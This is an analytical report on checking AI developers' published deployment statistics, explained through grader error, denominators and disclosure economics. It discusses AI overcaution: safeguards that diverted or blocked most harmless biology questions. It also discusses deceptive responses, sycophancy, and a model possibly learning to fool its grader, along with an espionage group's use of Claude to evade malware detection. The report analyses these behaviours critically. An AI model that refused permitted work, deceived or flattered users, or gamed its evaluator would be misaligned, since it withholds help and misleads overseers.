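# Verifying the Statistics AI Developers Publish About Their Own Products

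## What AI developers publish about their products in use, and what outsiders can see

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish deployment statistics, which are figures about their products in public use. A developer may estimate what share of its users are in a mental-health crisis, how often its chatbot misleads people, how many requests it refuses, or how many accounts it has closed for abuse. Deployment statistics differ from benchmark scores, which measure how a model does on a fixed set of test questions that an outsider can, at least in principle, rerun.

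Small percentages matter here because so many people use AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scorecard of openness at AI companies, cites a Microsoft estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users within three years. If one in a thousand of them were in crisis, that would be 1.2 million people.

AI developers calculate these figures from production traffic, the real conversations and requests that a deployed product handles. They hold that traffic and their users expect it to stay confidential, so an outsider who doubts a figure cannot check it by recounting.

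### Five kinds of figure

Some figures describe users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. Wan and colleagues single out OpenAI for disclosing much more than Anthropic about mental health after release. A figure like OpenAI's is called a prevalence, which is the share of messages, conversations or users in which something occurs over a stated period.

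Other published statistics describe how often a model misbehaves in production traffic. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses were deceptive, down from 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. It measured both rates on conversations it described as "representative of" real ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI itself decided what counted as representative and as deception.

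A third group covers refusals and interventions, when a model declines a request or a filter blocks it. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a new filter against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) would raise refusals on its production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. This figure gives only the increase, so a customer who wants to know how many harmless requests Claude, Anthropic's model, turns down would also need the overall rate.

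Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company's file in the Transparency Index, gives enforcement counts of 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversed bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded, but that doesn't show what share of all bans were sound, because only about one banned account in twenty appealed. A spammer with a hundred throwaway accounts has no reason to appeal, and an innocent user may just sign up with a competitor. Calculating the share of accounts that were banned would also require the total number of accounts, and when the Index asked for monthly users, Anthropic answered, "We cannot disclose this information."

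The last kind of publication, the case report of misuse, gives no rates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to monitor whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. OpenAI also publishes such cases, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which grades companies on safety, credits it with regularly disclosing malicious misuse.

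Case reports contain many numbers, such as the 1.8 million Android apps that one criminal downloaded to search for passwords and keys, but each number describes a single case. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. They are good evidence that a kind of abuse happens and of how it works, but not of how common it is. Because they name techniques, targets and software, security firms can compare some of the details with what they have seen themselves. Anthropic's observation that AI directly executed or orchestrated a majority of the cyber operations in the report applies only to the cases it selected.

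### Counting in 10,000 conversations

Companies produce prevalence figures by having an automated grader, rather than staff, label millions of chats. The grader is either a classifier or another AI model working from written instructions. It wrongly flags some chats and misses others, and both kinds of mistake affect the published figure.

Suppose a developer uses its grader to flag which of 10,000 conversations involve a user in crisis, and 50 actually do.

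| | Grader flags it | Grader does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User in crisis | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| User not in crisis | 100 | 9,850 | 9,950 |
| Total | 140 | 9,860 | 10,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the grader flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 9,850 of 9,950, or about 99%. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, is much lower, at 40 of 140, or under 29%.

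If the developer publishes the raw share of flagged conversations, it reports a prevalence of 1.4% when the true figure is 0.5%. The error comes almost entirely from the 1% of ordinary conversations that the grader flags wrongly, because there are 199 ordinary conversations for every real crisis. The flagged share equals the prevalence times the recall, plus the share of non-cases times the false alarm rate, so when the prevalence is tiny the second term can be much larger than the first. A stricter grader can underestimate prevalence. One that flagged only 20 conversations, all of them correctly, would have perfect precision but would yield a prevalence of 0.2%, less than half the true figure. An outsider who knows only that a company used an automated grader therefore cannot tell whether the published number is too high or too low.

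Recall also matters when a developer reports finding no misuse. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and adds that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work. The count of zero could mean that there was no such activity, perhaps because the safeguards worked, or that a detector with poor recall missed it.

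The denominator is whatever a rate is counted over. Suppose the 10,000 conversations come from 2,000 people and contain 100,000 messages, and the 50 real crises involve 40 people and 150 messages. Then 0.5% of conversations show a crisis, 2% of users do, and 0.15% of messages do. All three figures are correct, so a company could publish the second to look vigilant or the third to look safe. The period also matters, since more people will have at least one crisis in a year than in a week.

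Published percentages are easy to misread when the denominator is unclear. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber abuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of that study, reports that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malware. That is about 560 of the accounts Anthropic caught. The figure does not show how many Claude users write malware, and it may not describe the offenders Anthropic missed, who could well have been doing something harder to spot. Statistics unrelated to misuse can have the same problem. Anthropic has stated that Claude 4 needs to shorten its displayed reasoning "about 5% of the time", which could mean 5% of replies, of users' sessions, or of some test set.

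### What stays inside the company

Outsiders who want to check one of these numbers first need the logs, which they do not have. Even a company willing to share its logs could not share all of them for long. Anthropic told the Index that within 30 days it deletes chats from users who opt out of training and conversations that users delete themselves. Most users would approve of these deletions, but they mean that an inspector who arrives six months after a figure is published would find part of the evidence gone.

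Statistics about how people use a product depend heavily on the grader that classifies the conversations and on its instructions. "Signs of crisis" could include a novelist drafting a suicide scene or a nurse asking about overdoses, depending on a few sentences of guidance that the public rarely sees. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, describes a milder version of this problem. A system card is the technical document that a developer publishes with a new model. Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because they depended on internal testing frameworks, private methods or very large computing budgets. The reviewers found similar practices across the industry. Outsiders checking test results can at least send prompts to the same model, but they cannot see the prompts in production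 traffic.

The sampling rule determines whose conversations are counted. A sample might cover the free app and leave out paying businesses, or leave out everyone who refused to share data. Anthropic would not give the Index its split between consumer and business use, so a reader cannot tell how much of its traffic a figure from the consumer app would describe. Some developers have incomplete information themselves. Wan and colleagues note that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, report that they lack information from their customers about how, and how intensively, people use their models.

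Finally, the figures that a company measures but does not publish are the hardest to reason about, because outsiders do not know how many there are. A company that tracks ten kinds of misbehavior can report only the three that improved without saying anything false. Placement can also obscure bad results. Simula's reviewers found that Anthropic had disclosed declines in safety, including in how its model handles self-harm risks, but had put them under a reassuring headline.

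### Why the logs are private

Privacy is the best reason for developers not to publish users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers, and removing names from a long personal conversation does not reliably hide who wrote it. Publishing these conversations would harm users, and the ones that matter most for a statistic about users in crisis are also the ones that could most hurt the people who wrote them.

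Companies also cite trade secrets and security as reasons not to disclose. On 27 of the Index's 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary and that it withholds it to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons, which Wan and colleagues set out, including reverse engineering by competitors, the poisoning of training data by attackers and the difficulty of measuring some effects at all. Asked about security incidents, Anthropic argued that publicizing them would show attackers its weak points and tie up its security staff with frantic customers. The security argument has some merit for deployment statistics too, since a developer that published the exact instructions of its abuse detector would help abusers avoid detection.

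These reasons justify less secrecy than companies practice. Privacy is a reason to withhold conversations, but it is little reason to withhold a denominator, a sampling rule or a measured error rate, none of which identifies anybody. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, concludes in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that providers which host their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. Anthropic has done so, publishing analyses drawn from a million consumer conversations.

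The security argument also has limits. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index describe how they guard their models against theft, a highly sensitive subject. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, although both cite security when they decline to answer elsewhere. Companies can evidently publish some detail that informs the public without helping an attacker much. Wan and colleagues also suggest that companies have a motive they do not volunteer, since good capability scores attract customers while figures about risk may attract lawsuits.

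### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measure available of how much AI developers disclose. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, on which many products can run.) Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of its training data to its rules for users. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in the December 2025 edition. Scores in that edition ranged from 14 for Midjourney and xAI to 95 for IBM.

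Part of the fall reflects changes to the test rather than companies becoming more secretive. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the team had deliberately made several of them stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all four landed in the bottom half. But some of the decline is real. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven dropped, and Meta went from 60 to 31. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 30% of the companies approached agreed to file a report, down from 74% the year before. One that declined said it does not see itself as an AI developer. Some like-for-like comparisons also show a decline. In 2024 OpenAI pointed the Index to an account of how its reviewers and automated systems detect abuse, and of when they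 warn, suspend or ban a user. The document for its 2025 model, o3, offered little beyond a line about refusing to generate certain images.

Companies earned on average only 25% of the points for usage data, and none gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. This undermines many of the other figures, because readers need the amount of use to turn a count of bans or incidents into a rate.

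Two indicators bear directly on deployment statistics. One covers whether a developer publishes figures on how it enforces its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with the model. Anthropic earned that point with its ban counts and was the only company to earn all five points in the policy group. Meta earned only the two points that every company earned, so it missed this one. Oddly, Wan and colleagues cite Meta's enforcement reports for its social networks as an example of the practice. A developer earns the point by publishing the statistics, with no check on their accuracy, and would also earn it by admitting that it did not enforce its policy.

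The other indicator covers whether a company has a misuse incident reporting protocol, meaning a stated policy on how to report misuse, how fast the company will respond, and when it will make the results public. IBM has one, since it earned every point in the group on monitoring after release. At least five of the 13 companies fell short. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned no points in that group, and Anthropic scored zero on this indicator despite its threat reports because it has no published policy on when it discloses misuse. Anthropic therefore publishes cases when it sees fit. If it publishes few in a half-year, the reason could be less abuse, weaker detection or a decision to hold something back, and readers have no published rule to check against.

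Partnership on AI's April 2026 review reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Its staff read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from 13 organizations. They found more public information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but very little about harm. Providers report child sexual abuse material, as the law in some countries requires, but the prevalence of every other kind of misuse remains unknown. The review rates the leading companies' progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate, and that of the rest as limited. It also warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct disclosures privately to governments and other companies, so the public cannot use them.

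The statistics that companies do publish are hard to compare. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that AI companies should borrow from financial reporting by using standard formats, the same methods from year to year and a predictable schedule. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope consults for it, so they are promoting their own project, but the figures above support their argument. OpenAI's deception rate counts responses and its mental-health estimates count weekly users, while Anthropic counts banned accounts and extra refusals. The two companies' figures share no unit that a parent or regulator could use to judge which product is safer.

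## What a published figure supports on its own terms

Someone who has only a company's announcement can still work out what the company counted and which denominator and baseline it used, and can check whether the numbers fit together. OpenAI's mental-health estimates are a good example because the company published more than a dozen related figures at once. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model that OpenAI made with help from more than 170 clinicians, and estimates how many users and messages show three kinds of distress.

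### Users, messages and people

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The conversion into people comes from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* and assumes 800 million weekly users, the number ChatGPT then had. OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one kind, so adding the rows would count those users more than once. The number of people with at least one sign is between 1.2 million (if the groups overlap as much as possible) and just under 3 million (if they do not overlap).

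Some journalists mixed up the categories. Futurism reported that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, which is the sum of the suicidal and emotional-attachment groups. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07% figure, which covers only psychosis and mania.

The message rates are lower than the user rates because they are calculated over all messages from all users. For psychosis and mania, the user rate is seven times the message rate, so the average flagged user's weekly number of flagged messages is one-seventh of the average user's total messages. If the average user sends 28 messages a week, the average flagged user sends four flagged messages, or between two and six allowing for rounding. That would suggest more than a single stray remark. This calculation does not work for suicide, because OpenAI's user rate covers only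 explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

The estimate covers one week. Over a year, 560,000 people a week could be the same people throughout or 29 million different people, and the post doesn't indicate which. It also doesn't show whether ChatGPT worsens anyone's condition. Platformer presents the figures alongside a survey finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. But the survey measured thoughts over a year in one age group, while OpenAI estimated explicit statements in chats over a week, so the gap doesn't mean that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy.

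### Three measures of one improvement

OpenAI's headline was that the update had cut responses that fell short of its "desired behavior" by 65% to 80%. Further down, the post reports three separate measurements for each kind of distress.

| | Production traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Failures on an automated test, against August's GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
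| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% fewer | 39% fewer (n=677) | 73% to 8%, or 89% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (n=630) | 23% to 9%, or 61% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% fewer | 42% fewer (n=507) | 50% to 3%, or 94% fewer |

(OpenAI published the test scores as compliance, for example 27% rising to 92%. The last column turns them into failures so that all the columns measure the same kind of change.)

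So the same update made responses to people with severe symptoms 39%, 65% or 89% better, depending on the measurement. Part of the spread comes from the baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns start from the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had released on August 15. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that August, had already credited GPT-5 with more than 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. If a 25% cut and then a 65% cut applied to the same conversations, the total improvement over GPT-4o would be about 74%, nearly twice the 39% the clinicians found.

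The samples and the judges also differ, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. The clinicians rated responses to hard conversations using their own professional judgment. The production figure covers only "challenging" mental-health conversations and measures compliance with OpenAI's taxonomies, the detailed guides in which the company defines good and bad responses. OpenAI also used those guides to train the model, so the model should score well when a grader applies them, but a psychiatrist who never saw the guides may not notice part of that gain.

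The 89% is the least informative of the three about ordinary users. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, the company says it built the new tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A test like that favors any newer model. Suppose a teacher gives the questions one pupil got wrong to another pupil of equal ability. The second pupil will do much better on them than the first did. OpenAI's model surely improved, since the clinicians thought so too, but some unknown part of the jump from 27% to 92% comes from how the company chose the questions.

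The addendum's scores for mental health and emotional reliance match those in the post, but its self-harm scores do not. Compliance rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on one of the addendum's self-harm tests and from 80.5% to 89.0% on the other, while the post reports a rise from 77% to 91%. Failures fell by less than half on each of the addendum's tests and by 61% on the post's. The post probably used a different and harder set of conversations, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy.

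The 65% reduction in poor responses for production traffic is the figure closest to what users experienced, but it was published without a starting rate. If 20% of responses in these conversations were poor in August, 7% still were in October. If 2% were poor in August, 0.7% were in October. Out of a million such responses, 70,000 would be poor in the first case and 7,000 in the second. Both cases fit the published figure, and the August rate would have been enough to distinguish them. A regulator would presumably treat the two very differently.

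### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The prevalence estimates depend on a grader that sometimes errs, and there is a standard way to correct for this. The flagged rate is the sum of the real cases caught and the false alarms, and solving that sum for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, the formula converts the flagged rate of 1.4% to the true rate of 0.5%.

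OpenAI's post does not give the grader's sensitivity or specificity, and OpenAI does not state there whether it had already corrected the 0.07% for the grader's errors. If 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged, the estimate of the true rate of possible psychosis or mania depends on the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

| Specificity | 80% sensitivity | 50% sensitivity | 20% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
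| 100% | 0.088% | 0.14% | 0.35% |
| 99.99% | 0.075% | 0.12% | 0.30% |
| 99.95% | 0.025% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

With 80% sensitivity, lowering specificity from 99.99% to 99.95% adds four false alarms per 10,000 healthy users and cuts the estimate from 600,000 people to 200,000. At 99.93%, false alarms alone would account for the whole 0.07%, and there might be no real cases. The table's estimates range from 200,000 to 2.8 million people, and all are consistent with what OpenAI published.

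A grader's errors accumulate when a company counts users instead of messages. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and the company counts a user as soon as one message is flagged. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week then has a 0.05% chance of being counted that week, which is a specificity of 99.95% for users. Heavy users would be overrepresented in the count even if they were no more distressed than anyone else.

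OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and it compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. This suggests an overcount, but the grader also misses people, such as someone whose delusion reads like the plot of a novel, which lowers the count. The post does not give enough information to tell which error is larger.

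Human judgment is the usual remedy, but it is also shaky here. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If about half the responses were desirable, clinicians judging at random would agree half the time, so the reported agreement is only about 40% to 55% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. OpenAI gives no equivalent figure for the harder question behind the 0.07%, which is whether a stranger's messages show signs of psychosis.

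Researchers who use AI models as graders have begun to treat this correction as routine. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a calibration set, using those labels to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and publishing the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

When the grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one, the calibration formula divides by a number close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate then becomes unstable. Reusing one calibration for several models also assumes that the grader errs equally often on each of them. That assumption is doubtful for before-and-after comparisons like OpenAI's, since a newer model may have learned to phrase poor responses in ways that the grader marks as good.

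A published failure rate of zero may only mean that the grader missed the failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI grader that reported a 0% failure rate in a live system of transaction agents, though it caught only about 20% of known failure patterns. If a grader always misses one kind of failure, it will report a rate of zero for that kind, however common it is, and no formula can recover the true rate without human labels.

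### The critics, and what OpenAI published next

Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, responded in the New York Times the day after the post. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental-health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Tangermann reports in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* that Adler called the new statistics a "great first step" but objected that they came "without comparison to rates from the past few months". He challenged the company to "Prove it." In the version of the essay that DT Next ran as *Moral hazard*, he asks for regular reports, perhaps quarterly, and points out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other kinds of safety data. Raicu recalls in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that Adler had earlier argued that companies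 are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

Adler is right that one week's prevalence cannot support a claim of progress, and a second week's figure would not settle the matter either. Even if the model behaves as before, the share of users in distress can rise because ChatGPT gains users in a country with poor mental-health care, or fall because many people who are rarely in distress sign up. Altman's claim was about the product, so testing it would require comparing the rate of poor responses to people in distress, measured the same way in both periods.

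Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, three former US consumer-protection officials writing for Georgetown Law (2025), went further. They objected that OpenAI had not explained its choice of categories, described its method in detail, or committed to updating the figures. They also asked how independent the clinicians were, and concluded that "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics do not suffice". The complaint about categories is a little unfair, because OpenAI did explain that it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common and intense emergencies, and that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. However, it gave no reason for leaving out addiction, which was the critics' example. The complaint about method is stronger, because without the grader's error rates nobody can tell which cell in the table above applies.

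Both Adler and the Georgetown group wanted a series of comparable figures. OpenAI had warned in the post that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones", since its definitions and tools would keep changing. The warning is honest, and a company can also make its figures comparable by running the new method on old conversations or by publishing results from both methods for a while.

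OpenAI's next updates contained no new prevalence figures. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week. At October's rate, 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the update doesn't show that the rate had held. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports only relative gains on internal tests. In long conversations, for example, "safe-response performance" improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These percentages appear to describe growth in good responses, whereas October's described a fall in bad ones, so the two are not interchangeable. A 50% rise in safe responses could mean going from 60% to 90%, which removes three-quarters of the failures, or from 20% to 30%, which removes an eighth.

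In July 2026, OpenAI came closer to what its critics had asked for. To forecast how its new model would behave once released, it had the model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations and graded the results. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed responses on mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. Because the card gives the starting rate, a reader can see that this means about ten fewer bad replies in every 100,000. OpenAI also published its forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%.

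The absolute rates still need care. OpenAI used a loose test of statistical significance, which flags a difference in about one in ten comparisons when nothing has changed, and did not adjust for testing many categories. One of the two changes it reported could therefore be noise. The 0.03% rate of bad replies is also three times the share of messages that OpenAI estimated in October 2025 showed signs of psychosis or mania, though one would expect fewer bad replies than troubled messages. Either the 2026 category is broader, the traffic has changed, or the grader wrongly flags many replies. OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors.

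Comparing one system card with the next can be badly misleading. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of that model's replies would break its harassment policy, and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in such estimates. Three months later, it put the figure for GPT-5.6 at 8.6 per 100,000, or 0.0086%. Although the second estimate was 85% lower, OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it ran both models through the same process. It had changed its method so much between the two cards that it declared the older estimates not comparable.

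### Sycophancy in production

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports one of the better-designed production measurements of sycophancy but omits its most useful number. OpenAI ran early A/B tests, which give different models to different groups of users at the same time, and graded a random sample of the replies. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less prevalent among paying users. Because both models served users in the same period, a change in the user base cannot explain the drop, which is an advantage over October's before-and-after figures.

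The system card gives no starting rate for either group. Sycophantic replies might have fallen from 2% to 0.6% for free users and from 4% to 1% for paying users, in which case paying users would have seen the bigger improvement but still be getting more flattery. The card does include scores from a fixed set of test messages, 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5, but these measure the level of sycophancy on prompts that could provoke it, not the share of real replies that are sycophantic. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader, or a similar one, produced the published result, part of the drop may reflect the model learning what the grader penalizes. OpenAI reported 75% agreement with human checkers for its factual-error grader, but no such check beside the sycophancy figures.

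The measurement also went out of date quickly. Users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, and according to Tangermann, OpenAI brought the old model back and made the new one more sycophantic. The 69% and 75% figures come from early tests, so people who quoted them that autumn were describing a product that had since changed.

Anthropic publishes absolute rates in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found roughly 38,000 in which somebody wanted advice on what to do in their own life. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those conversations, in 25% of the ones about relationships and in 38% of the ones about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships first because they make up 12% of the advice conversations and so account for about a third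 of the sycophantic ones.

The 9% applies to about 6% of what people do with Claude. Anthropic did not measure flattery in the other 94%, where a user might be showing off a business plan or a poem, so "Claude is sycophantic 9% of the time" would misquote the finding. The grader was another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of its decisions by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. Grader error distorts this figure less than it does OpenAI's estimates because the behavior is much more common. If the grader caught 80% of sycophantic chats and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, a published 9% would mean a true rate of about 5%. Even with an error that large, a reader would learn that the problem is neither negligible nor universal.

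Anthropic reports a sycophancy rate of 18% when users push back and 9% when they do not. It also reports that users push back in 21% of relationship conversations and, on average, 15% of conversations in other domains. Combining these figures gives an overall rate of about 10%, and rounding does not quite explain the difference from the reported 9%. Perhaps the 15% is an average that counts small domains as heavily as large ones. The discrepancy is minor, but a reader can find it without access to the logs.

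Anthropic's claim of improvement is less well supported than its prevalence estimate. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice, in a test that gave the new model part of a real conversation in which an earlier Claude had already been sycophantic. Anthropic selected cases that older models had failed, as OpenAI did for its automated test. It says the conditions were deliberately adverse and that it cannot tell how much of the change its new training data caused. It does not report how often Opus 4.7 is sycophantic with ordinary users.

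An earlier Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), looked for a rarer and more serious problem through an automated analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It found a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and evidence that such distortion had happened in 0.048%, with a confidence interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. That interval is about as wide as sampling error alone would make it, so it leaves almost no room for mistakes by the grader. If the grader wrongly flagged four ordinary conversations in 10,000 and caught 80% of the real cases, the true rate would be about 0.01%, far outside the interval.

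The researchers also applied their rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and estimated that 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. This assumes that other chatbots' users are like Claude's. About 40% of Claude's conversations are software development and other technical work, which carry minimal risk of this kind. If those conversations contributed no cases, the rate in the rest would be nearly 0.13%, and a chatbot used mostly for companionship and advice could be well above the estimate.

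### "85% fewer" interventions

Anthropic's Fable 5 has safeguards that hand certain requests to a less capable Claude model, a handoff the company calls a fallback. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reported an 85% fall in all biology-related fallbacks "in our testing". A month later, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company announced that its newest biology safeguards intervene 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* presented the figure as a promise that medical or biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions.

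Each version of the figure has a different denominator. A patient asking about a blood test can reasonably expect far fewer interruptions under any of them. A pharmacologist who read only Axios would expect too much, because Anthropic still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to its Opus models.

The baseline matters even more. Anthropic writes that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so there was a lot of room to improve. If the launch version blocked 95 of every 100 harmless questions, an 85% cut would still leave 14 blocked, about one in seven. Anthropic does not publish the block rate before or after the cut.

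The only starting rate covers all of Fable 5's safeguards together. At launch, Anthropic reported that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If the figure was 4% and biology was behind half of those sessions, an 85% cut in biology interventions would lower the total to 2.3%. If biology was behind a tenth of them, the total would fall only to about 3.7%. The average is also a poor guide for any particular customer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions, and that another saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

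For cybersecurity, Anthropic announced 60% fewer false positives and, elsewhere in the same post, about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of its coding tool. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards blocked. Blocking those requests was correct under Anthropic's previous policy. Customers benefit from the drop whatever the cause, but a classifier can show a 60% improvement of this kind without getting any better at telling attackers from defenders.

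Every figure in this group counts harmless requests that the safeguards stopped. A looser classifier would produce the same gain but let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says it verified that the retrained biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how often the classifier misses such requests.

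## When companies choose to publish: theory and experiments

OpenAI did not publish the starting rate behind its 65% improvement, and Anthropic did not publish how often its biology safeguards miss dangerous requests. Readers have to decide what to infer from such omissions. Economists have studied the same problem since the early 1980s, in markets where sellers know more than buyers. They first concluded that sellers should almost never benefit from withholding information.

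### Why silence should unravel

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100. The seller may leave the box unlabeled but may not lie on a label. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should conclude the box is empty.

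Now suppose that many AI developers have each measured how often their chatbot fails its users. Readers know that the failure rates are spread evenly from 0 to 10%, but not which company has which rate. If every company stays silent, readers can only assume the average, 5%, so every company with a lower rate gains by publishing. Once those companies have published, the silent ones have rates between 5% and 10%, and readers assume 7.5%. Silent companies with rates below 7.5% then gain by publishing too, and readers raise their estimate to 8.75%, then 9.4%. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until readers take silence to mean 10% and only the worst company has nothing to gain from publishing.

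In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves the result without arguing round by round. Any company can publish its exact rate, so no company has to accept a worse reputation than it deserves. Readers who reason correctly are right on average, so one company could have a better reputation than it deserves only if another had a worse one. Every company therefore ends up with the reputation it deserves. The proof relies on readers who practice what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst that is consistent with what the company said.

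Such a reader would assume the worst value consistent with a vague figure, much as Grossman's buyers do with the apples. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and an extreme sceptic would take that to mean just under 5%. The same sceptic would infer a high starting rate from OpenAI's 65% reduction.

AI developers do not behave as if most of their readers were like this. If they did, each company's disclosure would push the others to disclose too, but companies have become less willing to file reports with the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

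### When readers cannot tell whether a company has measured

Milgrom's proof assumes that a buyer can check the claim "I have reported everything I know." In practice, a company can show a number it has, but it can hardly prove that it doesn't have one. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt their company's earnings. One of Dye's explanations is that investors are unsure whether the manager has the information.

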